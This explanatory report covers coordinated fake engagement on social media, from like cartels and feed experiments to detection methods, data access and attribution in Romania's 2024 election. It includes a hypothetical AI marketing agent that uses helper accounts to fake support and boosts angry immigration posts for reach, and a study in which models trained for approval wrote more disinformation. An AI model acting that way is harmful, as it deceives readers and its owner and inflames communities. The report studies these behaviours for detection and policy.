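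Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar tested which kind of cartel real groups resembled by measuring how similar commenters' content was to that of the person they commented on. Six groups accepted any topic and three were limited to particular topics. In the general groups, members' similarity scores were 0.058 lower than those of ordinary commenters, and random users' scores were 0.071 lower. Members were therefore about 18% of the way from a random user to an ordinary commenter (1 − 0.058 / 0.071). In the topic groups, members were about 70% of the way.

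Under several versions of this calculation, an advertiser who pays the full price for engagement from a general group gets an estimated 3–18% of its value, compared with 60–85% for a topic group. These estimates assume that similarity is a good measure of value to the advertiser. The study did not measure sales or how much real reach the members gained.

The amount of harm depends on which posts a group boosts and who sees them. A topic group may show a vegan's followers more vegan recipes that they enjoy, while a general group may show them advertisements for steak. Even with a topic group, advertisers who pay full price lose 15–40% of the value, and authors outside the group may lose places in the feed.

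### When nobody intended the harm

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The number of likes on a post may be a reasonable guide to how much readers enjoyed it, as long as readers choose freely what to like. Once a company pays an employee to increase likes, the employee has a reason to look for the easiest way to get them, which may have little to do with enjoyment. An AI agent could find such methods faster because it can try many tactics and keep whichever gets the most likes.

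In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a bicycle shop tells an AI marketing agent to show the shop's account to as many people as possible. The agent can use the shop's account and a set of helper accounts, which together can make 1,000 likes or re-shares a day. It leaves friendly comments from the shop's account under other people's posts. It then discovers that boosting those posts brings more people to the shop's comments, and compares three ways to use its daily actions.

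| What the agent boosts | Daily views of the shop's account or comments | Customers per 10,000 views | Customers per day | Extra daily views of divisive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's own posts | 2,000 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Local posts about cycling | 5,000 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Angry local posts about immigration | 12,000 | 2 | 2.4 | 40,000 |

The agent chooses the angry posts because they bring the most views. The shop gets fewer customers than it would from either alternative, and local people see angry posts 40,000 more times a day. Real residents on both sides of the argument wrote those posts. The agent has no political aim, and the owner may not know what it is doing.

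If the owner had told the agent to bring in customers, it would have chosen the cycling posts. That would have spared residents the extra angry posts, but the helper accounts would still have faked support unless the owner had also forbidden the agent from using them. An investigator who saw only the boosted posts could easily mistake the shop's accounts for a political operation. The motive doesn't change the effect on residents, but an owner who hadn't intended any of this might stop it as soon as someone pointed it out.

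*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a related risk, that models trained to win an audience's approval become less truthful. El and Zou used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing social media posts about news articles, and 20 simulated readers, played by another AI model, chose the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning posts. The table shows the results from one version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict the readers' thoughts about the posts.

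| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Contests won against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before training | 1.66% | 7.78% |
| Posts with disinformation, after training | 4.79% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, before training | 1.60% | 0.98% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour, after training | 1.86% | 1.37% |

The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9%, so training for approval can make a model less truthful but doesn't always do so. The abstract's "7.5% engagement boost" means that Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, 7.5 percentage points above half, not that its posts received 7.5% more likes.

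**These models wrote posts and did not choose which existing posts to boost.** The experiment supports the general concern about engagement targets, but does not show that the bicycle shop's agent would behave as described. El and Zou checked only the sales pitches to see whether the gains carried over to human readers. Orlando and colleagues' simulation of AI campaign operators is closer to the shop's case in that its agents chose what to re-share, but their goal was openly political from the start.

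### Whether changed feeds change attitudes

A campaign that changes what people see may not change what they think. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested the link between the two with 1,256 X users in the United States during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. An AI model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party.

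After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more for others. A control group in each part of the experiment kept its normal feed. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 points | +0.15 to +4.06 |
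| More hostile posts | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both effects are statistically significant, though the true effects could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final version published in *Science* in 2025, summarises the effect as two points. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while using X, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

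The study found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This weakens an assumption in the bicycle shop example, because an agent seeking reach might favour political posts without favouring the angriest.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, switching raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage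 points.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, and neither switch significantly changed partisanship or hostility towards the other party. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues partly explain why switching the algorithm off did not have a comparable effect: it had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts afterwards. People who had chosen different feeds before the study may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

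The finding about follows could also apply to fake engagement. If fake likes lead a real person to see a post and follow its author, that person may keep seeing the author's posts after the platform deletes the likes.

Neither experiment measured the effect of fake engagement. Piccardi and colleagues placed posts directly in people's feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues switched an entire ranking system on or off. A campaign that uses fake accounts first has to get the platform to show a post to more people, which it may fail to do. Even if it succeeds, it may add only one or two posts to a person's feed.

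Piccardi and colleagues added an average of 10.9 hostile posts a day for a week, or about 76 posts, and warmth fell by 2.48 points. An investigator can't apply that 2.48-point effect to everyone who saw one boosted post. If every post had contributed equally, one extra post would have lowered warmth by about 0.03 points. The true relationship may be quite different, because a single shocking post could matter more than dozens of routine ones.

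### Fans, true posts and small effects

Fan clubs, political parties and advertisers also organise engagement, and much of it is widely accepted. Readers can see from the label on an advertisement that someone paid for its position. A fan club's likes may make a song look more popular with other people than it is, but they come from real fans, while likes from fake accounts suggest fans who don't exist. This difference is enough to separate most ordinary campaigning from manipulation.

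Likes from real supporters can also distort what people see. Suppose a party asks 5,000 members to like every post by its leader, and many do so without reading them. Their support for the party is genuine, but their likes are poor evidence that the posts are worth reading, and those likes can push other posts down just as fake ones can. Asia Economy's *7 Key Members of Gyeonggomo Involved in 'Druking Manipulation' Fined* reports that some people in Druking's group pressed the like and dislike buttons themselves, so the use of software does not settle whether likes are harmful. A platform may reasonably decide to give such organised likes less weight without punishing the people who gave them.

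Boosting a true post can still deceive readers, because they also draw conclusions from the number beside it. Someone who sees 10,000 likes will usually assume that about 10,000 people liked the post, which can be false even if every word of the post is true. A selection of true posts can also mislead, as the nine comments against the bridge did. The objection that boosting a true post deceives nobody would be much stronger if a platform showed no counts and the boost did not change any post's position, because readers would then have nothing false to rely on.

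Measured effects on opinion are often small. That is a good reason to doubt claims that fake likes decided an election, such as Romania's in 2024, without evidence of how many voters they reached and how those voters responded. A small average effect could still matter in a very close contest, but so could many other things, and the possibility alone is not evidence that it happened. Several of the harms do not depend on changing opinions. Smith's scheme took money from musicians without changing anyone's views, and the South Korean company lost its advertising space whatever its customers thought of it. Investigators can establish such harms from payment or ranking records.

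## Detecting coordinated engagement

Tools that check posts for banned phrases, scam links or copied text have little to check when an account only likes, follows or re-shares. The only evidence is a record of which account acted on which item, and when.

Investigators have to examine groups of accounts, because one account's record seldom shows whether its activity is coordinated. An account that liked 20 posts by the same politician in one evening may be run by a bot or an admirer. If 300 accounts liked the same 20 posts that evening and hardly anything else, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) make the same point about usernames. They treat a group of accounts that swap names in rotation as abnormal, even though it is normal for a single account to change its name.

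Tools that score individual accounts as bot-like or human-like are not enough to detect coordinated engagement. Pacheco and colleagues looked at such scores for three sets of coordinated Twitter accounts, and in two of them most accounts scored as human-like.

### Building a co-action network

A co-action occurs when two accounts take the same action on the same item, for example by liking the same post. A co-action network links accounts that do this more often, or closer together in time, than chance would explain. The accounts need not follow each other or have had any contact, as *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out. Pacheco and colleagues' method works with many kinds of action. Applied to likes, it runs as follows:

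1. **Make a table** with a row for each account and a column for each post, and mark who liked what.
2. **Give popular posts less weight**, because two accounts that both liked a viral video have little in common.
3. **Calculate how similar** each pair of accounts is.
4. **Set a time window** if timing matters, so that two likes count as a match only if they came close together.
5. **Apply a threshold** and keep only the strongest links.
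6. **Find clusters** of accounts that the remaining links connect.
7. **Review the clusters by hand** to see what the accounts have in common and whether there is an innocent explanation.

A common way to weight the posts is:

weight = ln(number of accounts / number of accounts that liked the post)

Among a million accounts, a post that half of them liked has a weight of 0.69, and a post that 100 of them liked has a weight of 9.21. The similarity of two accounts is then:

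similarity = sum of squared weights of posts both liked / (length of A × length of B)

An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of everything it liked. Suppose A liked the viral post and two obscure posts, and C liked the viral post and a different obscure one. If every post counted equally, their similarity would be 0.41. With the weights above, it is 0.004. If B liked the same three posts as A, the similarity between A and B is 1 under either weighting.

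It also helps to calculate how much overlap to expect by chance. If two accounts each like 20 of 10,000 posts at random, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 posts, so an actual overlap of 15 would be striking.

That calculation assumes that every post was equally likely to get a like, which is rarely true. If both people saw only the 30 most popular posts and each liked 20 of them, chance would give an overlap of about 13, and 15 would be unremarkable. If both were cyclists who each liked 20 posts from a pool of 100 about cycling, the expected overlap would be 4. An overlap of 15 would still be surprising, but far less so than the first calculation suggested. Pacheco and colleagues propose shuffling the real table many times to see how often a given similarity arises by chance. If the shuffling keeps each post's popularity, it accounts for viral posts but not for the shared interest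 in cycling.

Large datasets also produce many matches by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. Even if every account liked 20 of the 10,000 posts at random, about 350 million pairs would share at least two likes, and nearly 4 million would share at least three. In a large dataset, two or three shared likes are therefore not evidence of coordination, even though that overlap would be unlikely for any particular pair.

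Pacheco and colleagues used this approach on retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria. They left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. Accounts in one of the remaining clusters retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets, and accounts in another retweeted messages attacking them. The method found both clusters because it ignores the content of the posts, which is also why it could not show which group, if either, was fake.

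Strict thresholds reduce false alarms but miss some coordinated accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025), which compares several detectors, notes that dropping users with fewer than ten relevant actions excluded some who were coordinated. This filter would miss many of the accounts in a campaign that uses each one only a few times.

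### How close in time is suspicious

Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested time windows from ten seconds to one day on 14 campaigns whose members were already known. They linked accounts that reposted the same post within the same window, then checked how many accounts in each resulting group belonged to the campaign.

The groups found in short time windows usually consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, but how often a short window contained such a group varied greatly by campaign. It happened more than 80% of the time for campaigns linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and to Ghana and Nigeria, but almost never for a campaign linked to Armenia and one of two linked to Venezuela. Longer windows revealed slower campaigns but also drew in ordinary users who had reposted the same popular material.

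Panayiotou and colleagues calculated the high precision at short windows using only windows with at least one group in which campaign accounts were the majority, so it does not measure precision across all flagged groups. Making the windows overlap, to avoid splitting pairs of reposts across a boundary, brought little benefit. An investigator who does not know a campaign's pace should run the analysis at several window lengths and report the results for each.

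### Accounts that act in step

By 2013, Facebook was using a system called CopyCatch to find groups of accounts that had liked the same Pages at around the same time. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) defines a suspicious group by its number of accounts, its number of Pages, the length of the time window and the share of the Pages that each account must have liked within the window. If the settings were 20 accounts, five Pages, one week and 80%, the system would look for at least 20 accounts that had each liked at least four of the same five Pages, with the likes for any one Page falling within a week. Each Page has its own week, so the group may have liked one in January and another in July.

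CopyCatch starts from many randomly chosen likes, because checking every combination of accounts and Pages would take far too long. From each starting point, it moves the time windows to take in more likes, then swaps Pages for others that the same accounts also liked, and repeats both steps until the group stops growing.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found that the likes in all of them involved deceit. With so small a sample, the true share of clusters wrongly flagged could still have been as high as about 13%. Fake accounts produced the likes in only five clusters. Malicious browser extensions produced them in 13, which suggests that many of the accounts belonged to real people who did not know what their browsers were doing. Treating every flagged account as fake would have punished these people too.

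CopyCatch also limits what a group can do without being detected. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with thresholds of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. Under these thresholds, even someone with 1,000 accounts would soon be unable to add more than about three likes a day to each additional Page without forming a suspicious group. Limiting each account separately would be much less effective, because an operator could use more accounts.

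A later Facebook system, SynchroTrap, extended the idea to actions that people can repeat, such as uploading photos, and to following accounts on Instagram. It measures the similarity of two accounts as the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions across both. If two accounts each follow 20 people and 15 of the follows match, their similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports that SynchroTrap found over two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns in August 2013. Security staff checked random samples for each type of action and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed 555,000 of the 730,000 accounts that SynchroTrap caught liking Pages.

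Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony to the economic constraints on sellers. A client typically orders a certain number of likes or followers, and the seller has to direct many accounts at one target to deliver them by a deadline. The seller also has a limited number of machines and internet addresses and reuses them across accounts. Only the platform can see those addresses, but the shared targets and deadlines can also appear in public data.

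### Unusually dense blocks

Timing is of less use when a seller delivers slowly. FRAUDAR, a system for finding fake followers and reviews, looks instead for a set of accounts and targets with far more links between them than their numbers would suggest. It measures density as:

density = total weight of links inside the set / number of accounts and targets in the set

If 100 accounts all follow the same 20 clients, and every link has a weight of 1, the density is 2,000 links / 120 accounts, or about 16.7. If 100 ordinary accounts have only 50 such links to 20 other accounts, the density is 50 / 120, or about 0.4.

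FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or target that contributes the least weight. It records the density after each removal and keeps the densest set. Links to popular targets have less weight, as in the co-action method. Following celebrities to look normal does not reduce the density of the block an account forms with its clients, because those links lie outside the block.

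In a network of 1.47 billion follow links on Twitter, FRAUDAR found a dense block of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. Density alone would not have proved that they used these services, because a small community of poets who all follow one another also forms a dense block.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Programmers publish software projects, called repositories, on the website GitHub. Users can star a repository, which is similar to liking a post, and many people consider the number of stars when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduced StarScout, a detector of fake stars, and applied it to public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars.

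StarScout looks for accounts that star a single repository and do almost nothing else. It also uses the CopyCatch method to find groups of at least 50 accounts that act together across at least ten repositories, each of which gets at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. Using both patterns, StarScout identified about 6 million suspected fake stars.

Many of those stars went to repositories that had probably not bought any. He and colleagues infer that fake accounts also star popular projects to look genuine. So they kept only repositories that had received more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, where these made up most of that month's stars and more than a tenth of the repository's total. This left 18,617 repositories, about 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars.

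He and colleagues did not buy stars to test the detector, because that would have funded the sellers. They checked it in two other ways:

- **Known cases.** In a separately documented network that spread malicious software, StarScout found 81% of the 847 repositories and 76% of the 15,672 accounts.
- **Later deletion.** By January 2025, 90% of the repositories and 57% of the accounts that StarScout identified had disappeared from GitHub, compared with about 5% and 4% in random samples.

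The deletions are strong evidence that StarScout finds problematic repositories, but weaker evidence that it recognises fake stars. GitHub may have removed many of the repositories because they contained malicious software, regardless of who starred them. He et al. say their evidence would not justify punishing anyone without private data such as IP addresses. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of the repositories it flagged, it would have wrongly flagged about 180.

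Fake stars increased sharply in 2024. In July, 16.7% of repositories that received at least 50 stars had suspected fake-star campaigns. But only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with suspected campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending list, which covered five programming languages. This suggests that the list filtered out most of the fake popularity, though the stars still counted towards the totals that visitors saw.

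The study also estimated whether fake stars attracted real ones, using a statistical model that followed repositories from month to month.

| Change linked to 1% more stars in a given month | Real stars | Fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| Real stars one month later | +0.36% | +0.07% |
| Real stars two months later | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Real stars in each month after that | +0.10% | −0.04% |

By this estimate, a repository that doubled its fake stars in one month would gain about 5% more real stars in the next. The benefit disappeared within two months, after which a history of fake stars was associated with slightly slower growth. The researchers suggest that visitors may have noticed the lack of real activity behind the stars.

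The model cannot prove cause and effect, because an inexperienced developer might both buy stars and run a project that few people like. It is also of little use for understanding the typical campaign, because about 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, too short for a month-by-month model to track. A few days of false popularity may be enough for someone spreading malicious software.

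### Tests on accounts that AI models run

Changes in an account's behaviour over time can reveal manipulation, even if each action looks normal. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) turns an account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a re-share, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A similar string records the type of content in each post, such as links, images or hashtags. To look for coordination, the method splits the strings into sessions wherever the account was inactive for a long time and measures how much each session differs from the one before. A classifier then compares the pattern of these differences with those of accounts already known to be coordinated or not.

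They tested the method on a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams and other harmful material, together with 1,140 genuine accounts. They also used 32 information operations that Twitter had identified, with an equal number of ordinary accounts for each. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of coordinated accounts that the method catches):

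F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | AI-run botnet | Average over 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Same retweets | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Active at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Two older methods detected the AI-run accounts almost perfectly. The accounts' text was new, but they still retweeted the same posts and kept a schedule unlike real people's. The new method did better on average on the other campaigns, but not on all of them. Looking for shared retweets scored 0.98 on a campaign in Spain, compared with 0.81 for the new method, but scored zero on a campaign linked to China, where the new method scored 1.00.

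The new method had an advantage in this test because, before classifying each account, it had already learned from the other accounts in the dataset, including the campaign's other members. The scores therefore show how well it recognises more members of a known campaign, not whether it would discover a new one. The method also does not use likes or follows, which Ariyarathne and colleagues leave for future work.

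*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added campaigns written by a language model to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign used 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to spread fictional claims among ordinary posts. The researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign, which is almost never true of real cases.

Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked well on campaigns with that feature and did no better than guessing on those without it. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, found every campaign that posted its message often, but did much worse on campaigns that posted their message less often. It still ranked most of their channels above most real ones, but at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign,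 so an analyst starting at the top of the list would have spent nearly all their time on innocent channels.

The experiment tested posts, so its results apply only partly to likes. Rewording can hide the fact that a message was copied, but a like on a given post is recorded the same way whatever led to it. Timing and volume matter for both posts and likes. An AI agent that judges each post separately is less likely than a script to repeat a fixed sequence or timetable, and if it also has varied interests and habits, its campaign activity makes up a smaller share of its record. Rules that look for identical behaviour will therefore miss more accounts, and investigators will need longer records to see a pattern.

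Accounts with a common goal still leave traces, because they have to give the same people or causes enough support to make a difference, often by a certain date. An investigator can look for this shared support by grouping the data by beneficiary. If all the posts that support one candidate count as a single item, accounts that each boost different posts for that candidate will still appear together. The candidate's real supporters will also appear in that group, which makes the comparison with ordinary users even more important.

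### Why half the flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if few accounts are coordinated. Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 coordinated accounts and 9,900 others, so about 51% of the flagged accounts would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
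|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Not coordinated | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

Of the 19,400 flags, 9,500 (49%) are correct. If 0.1% of accounts were coordinated, only 9% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Published scores often make detection look more reliable than it would be on a real platform, because researchers test on equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts. The score of 0.94 for the AI-run botnet corresponds to catching about 94% of the bots and wrongly flagging about 6% of the other accounts. If 1% of a platform's accounts were coordinated, only about one flag in seven would be correct at those rates. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) adds that randomly chosen ordinary users make a test too easy, and recommends including genuine users who post as often as bots do.

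SynchroTrap shows that high precision is possible at scale. If 1% of the two million accounts it flagged were false positives, that would be about 20,000 accounts, or 0.003% of the more than 600 million people who used Facebook each day. It achieved this precision partly by ignoring clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, so it missed small campaigns.

Checking flagged accounts with a second test can help a great deal. If both tests had the same error rates and their mistakes were unrelated, 9,025 coordinated accounts and only 99 others would fail both. But the mistakes are often related. For example, a devoted fan may look suspicious both for what they like and for when they like it.

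### Fans, activists and people who use AI assistants

Accounts that a detector correctly identifies as coordinated can still belong to real people. When Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of hashtags, the largest cluster on one day in October 2018 had 404 members. They had all posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent the president a message calling for stricter gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. The posting was coordinated and automated, but the accounts may well have belonged to people who supported the cause and had chosen to use the app.

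Fans of an artist can look coordinated without any plan, because they get a notification at the same moment and like the new video within minutes. Di Marco and colleagues note that viral trends and memes often produce aligned activity through shared emotion or identity. Such groups usually have one interest in common, whereas accounts that sell engagement tend to serve unrelated clients. If the same 200 accounts boost a dentist, a cryptocurrency and a candidate for mayor, shared enthusiasm is unlikely to be the reason. Accounts that boost only one client may still be coordinated, since a political operation may have just one.

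False alarms can also fall mainly on particular communities. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their detector to catch eight of the ten channels in one of the quiet campaigns. At that setting, it also flagged about 17% of the real channels, or up to 32. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same sources were most at risk. A platform that acted on the flags without checking them would have penalised some political communities far more than others.

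People who let AI assistants act for them may also cause false alarms. If thousands of people ask assistants built on the same model to find and like good posts about climate policy, the assistants may choose many of the same posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated Telegram with 100 AI agents, each modelled on a real channel. Of the messages the agents forwarded, 3.2% were forwarded by four or more agents, compared with 1.1% for the real channels. The agents' posts were also so alike that the typical channel's score for suspicious similarity was about 40 times higher than in the real data, and a campaign hidden among them no longer stood out. All the agents ran on one model, so a mixture of assistants might behave less uniformly.

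In the simulation, some agents that followed campaign channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them. On a real platform, a detector could likewise mistake people persuaded by a campaign for members of it. Records from before the campaign can help separate the two, since a persuaded reader's account usually has a history unrelated to the campaign.

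### What outsiders can see

Many of these methods need a list of who acted on what, and outsiders often cannot get one. In June 2024 X made likes private. Anyone can still see how many likes a post has, but only its author can see which accounts gave them. The change protects people who do not want to publicise what they like, but it also prevents outside researchers from building a co-action network from likes on X. Researchers can still study reposts, which remain public, but they would not be able to see a campaign that only liked posts.

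Bulk data has also become harder to get. X ended free access to its data interface for most researchers in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users the same year. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions. GitHub is a rare exception, and He and colleagues write that they could not have done their study without its openness.

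Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, can apply directly to the platform for data that is already public.

Researchers who want private data, such as the identities behind likes, must apply to a national regulator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. A journalist without a partner at a research organisation cannot use this route. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds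 that it does not have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or confidential information.

Researchers have been able to apply for private data since 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. Under the rules, they can request data such as users' engagement histories and records of what individual users saw. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made public data too difficult for researchers to obtain, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

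A researcher who wants to detect coordinated engagement should ask the platform for a coded identifier for each account, the item it acted on, the type of action and the exact time. The request should include actions the platform has since removed, because a campaign may otherwise be missing from the data. It should also cover a sample of equally active accounts that nobody suspects, because without them the researcher cannot estimate how many accounts are wrongly flagged.

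## Finding who is behind the engagement

Clustering methods can show that 300 accounts liked the same posts at the same times, but not who arranged it. A candidate's staff, a marketing firm, a foreign government or a rich admirer could each buy the same kind of likes from the same seller. An investigator who names the wrong buyer may do more harm than the likes did, especially just before an election.

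### Five claims that need different evidence

A headline such as "Candidate used AI bots to fake support" combines five claims: the accounts act under a common plan, software carries out their actions, an AI agent chooses those actions, one operator runs all the accounts, and a particular client paid. The table lists what each kind of investigator can usually see.

| Claim | Platform | AI company | Outside researcher | Court or prosecutor |
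|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts are coordinated | Every action and its exact time | The plan, if the operator wrote it with the company's model | Public reposts, comments and follows, but often not likes | Platform logs and the organisers' messages |
| The accounts are automated | Devices, internet addresses and login patterns | Requests that arrive from a program | Posting rhythms, which allow only an inference | Seized phones, servers and software |
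| An AI agent chooses the actions | Behaviour that suggests judgement, but seldom the model behind it | The instructions and the model's choices | Leaked instructions or text an agent posted by mistake | Source code and logs on seized machines |
| One operator runs them | Shared devices, phone numbers and recovery addresses | Shared accounts, payment details and instruction files | Shared websites, hosting and registration records | Contracts, staff testimony and company records |
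| A particular client paid | Only payments made through the platform | A client's name in a request, which proves little alone | Leaked invoices and public spending records | Bank transfers, invoices and tax files |

An investigator can establish some of these claims without the others. A party that pays 100 people to praise its leader leaves evidence of a client and a plan, but it may not use any automation. An AI company can watch an agent pick posts to like without knowing who is paying for it.

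AI companies sometimes get unusually direct evidence of who runs an operation because the operators tell the model about themselves. Anthropic tied three Iranian operations to state propaganda institutions partly because the users repeatedly named their workplaces, locations and roles. Users can lie about such details, so it mattered that branded footers on their documents and public information about the individuals supported what they had written.

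Courts usually get the most evidence of who is behind the engagement, but they get it late. In the music streaming case, prosecutors had an email in which Michael Smith counted his own automated accounts. An election can be over long before anyone obtains a document like that.

### Why a like is harder to trace than a text

Investigators can compare texts for repeated phrases, translation errors, shared sources and punctuation habits. Anthropic noticed coordination in one network of about 70 fake news sites when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Likes contain no text to compare, so two from the same operator look no more alike than two from strangers.

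A shop that sells likes uses the same accounts for many clients, so tracing the accounts may identify the shop but not who hired it. Some of the targets may not be clients, because sellers also have their accounts engage with popular posts to make the accounts look genuine, as He and colleagues inferred for GitHub stars.

The person who benefits from fake likes is an obvious suspect but may know nothing about them. An admirer could have bought them, as could a contractor who had promised results to the campaign. A rival could also buy clearly fake likes for a candidate and then tip off a journalist. At a few euros per hundred likes, this would cost less than most political advertising.

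Bayes' rule shows why benefit alone is weak evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the campaign paid) / P(evidence if a rival paid)

Suppose an investigator initially thinks the candidate's campaign is twice as likely as a rival to have bought the likes. Fake likes on the candidate's posts are equally probable in both cases, so they leave the odds at 2 to 1. The investigator then finds a payment from the campaign to the seller. If the chance of finding such a payment is 60% when the campaign bought the likes and 2% when a rival did (the campaign might have bought something else from the same firm), the odds rise to 60 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show how one payment record can be stronger evidence of who bought the likes than any number of additional fake likes.

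### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, four days after confirming the first-round result.

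Two days before the annulment, President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic service, SRI, described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had done little until 11 November. A late rush of real supporters could explain some of the 25,000, but it does not easily explain why a group of old accounts became active at the same time. The services suspected a state actor and described Russian methods of influence. The declassified notes showed no evidence of an order or payment from Russia.

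TikTok could see the logins and devices behind the accounts, and it initially reported removing a far smaller network of 78 accounts that supported Georgescu. It later reported another network of more than 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. TikTok's figures and SRI's measure different things. Accounts that support the same candidate are not necessarily controlled by the same people, and tracing a seller's accounts identifies the seller before it identifies a client.

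According to SRI's note, TikTok's data showed that one Romanian user had given $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu on the platform. Romanian prosecutors detained the user in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters. If the payments were for promotion, he paid for part of the campaign, but they don't show whether he acted on his own.

More than 100 influencers had made paid videos about the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and comments under the videos named Georgescu. In its note, the interior ministry treated this as part of his promotion. On 20 December the investigative outlet Snoop reported that Romania's tax authority had traced the money to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party had hired a communications agency, which used an online marketplace for influencers. The party confirmed hiring the agency but denied paying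 to promote Georgescu.

So a party may have paid for videos that helped an opponent, and the influencers may not have known whom they were helping. An investigator who assumed that whoever benefited had paid for the videos would have accused the wrong client. Much of the videos' effect also came from the comments, which turned a message about no one in particular into support for one man. The tax records do not show who organised the comments, and they do not explain the 25,000 accounts or the $381,000. The Liberal payment therefore does not rule out a foreign campaign, nor do the 25,000 accounts prove that there was one.

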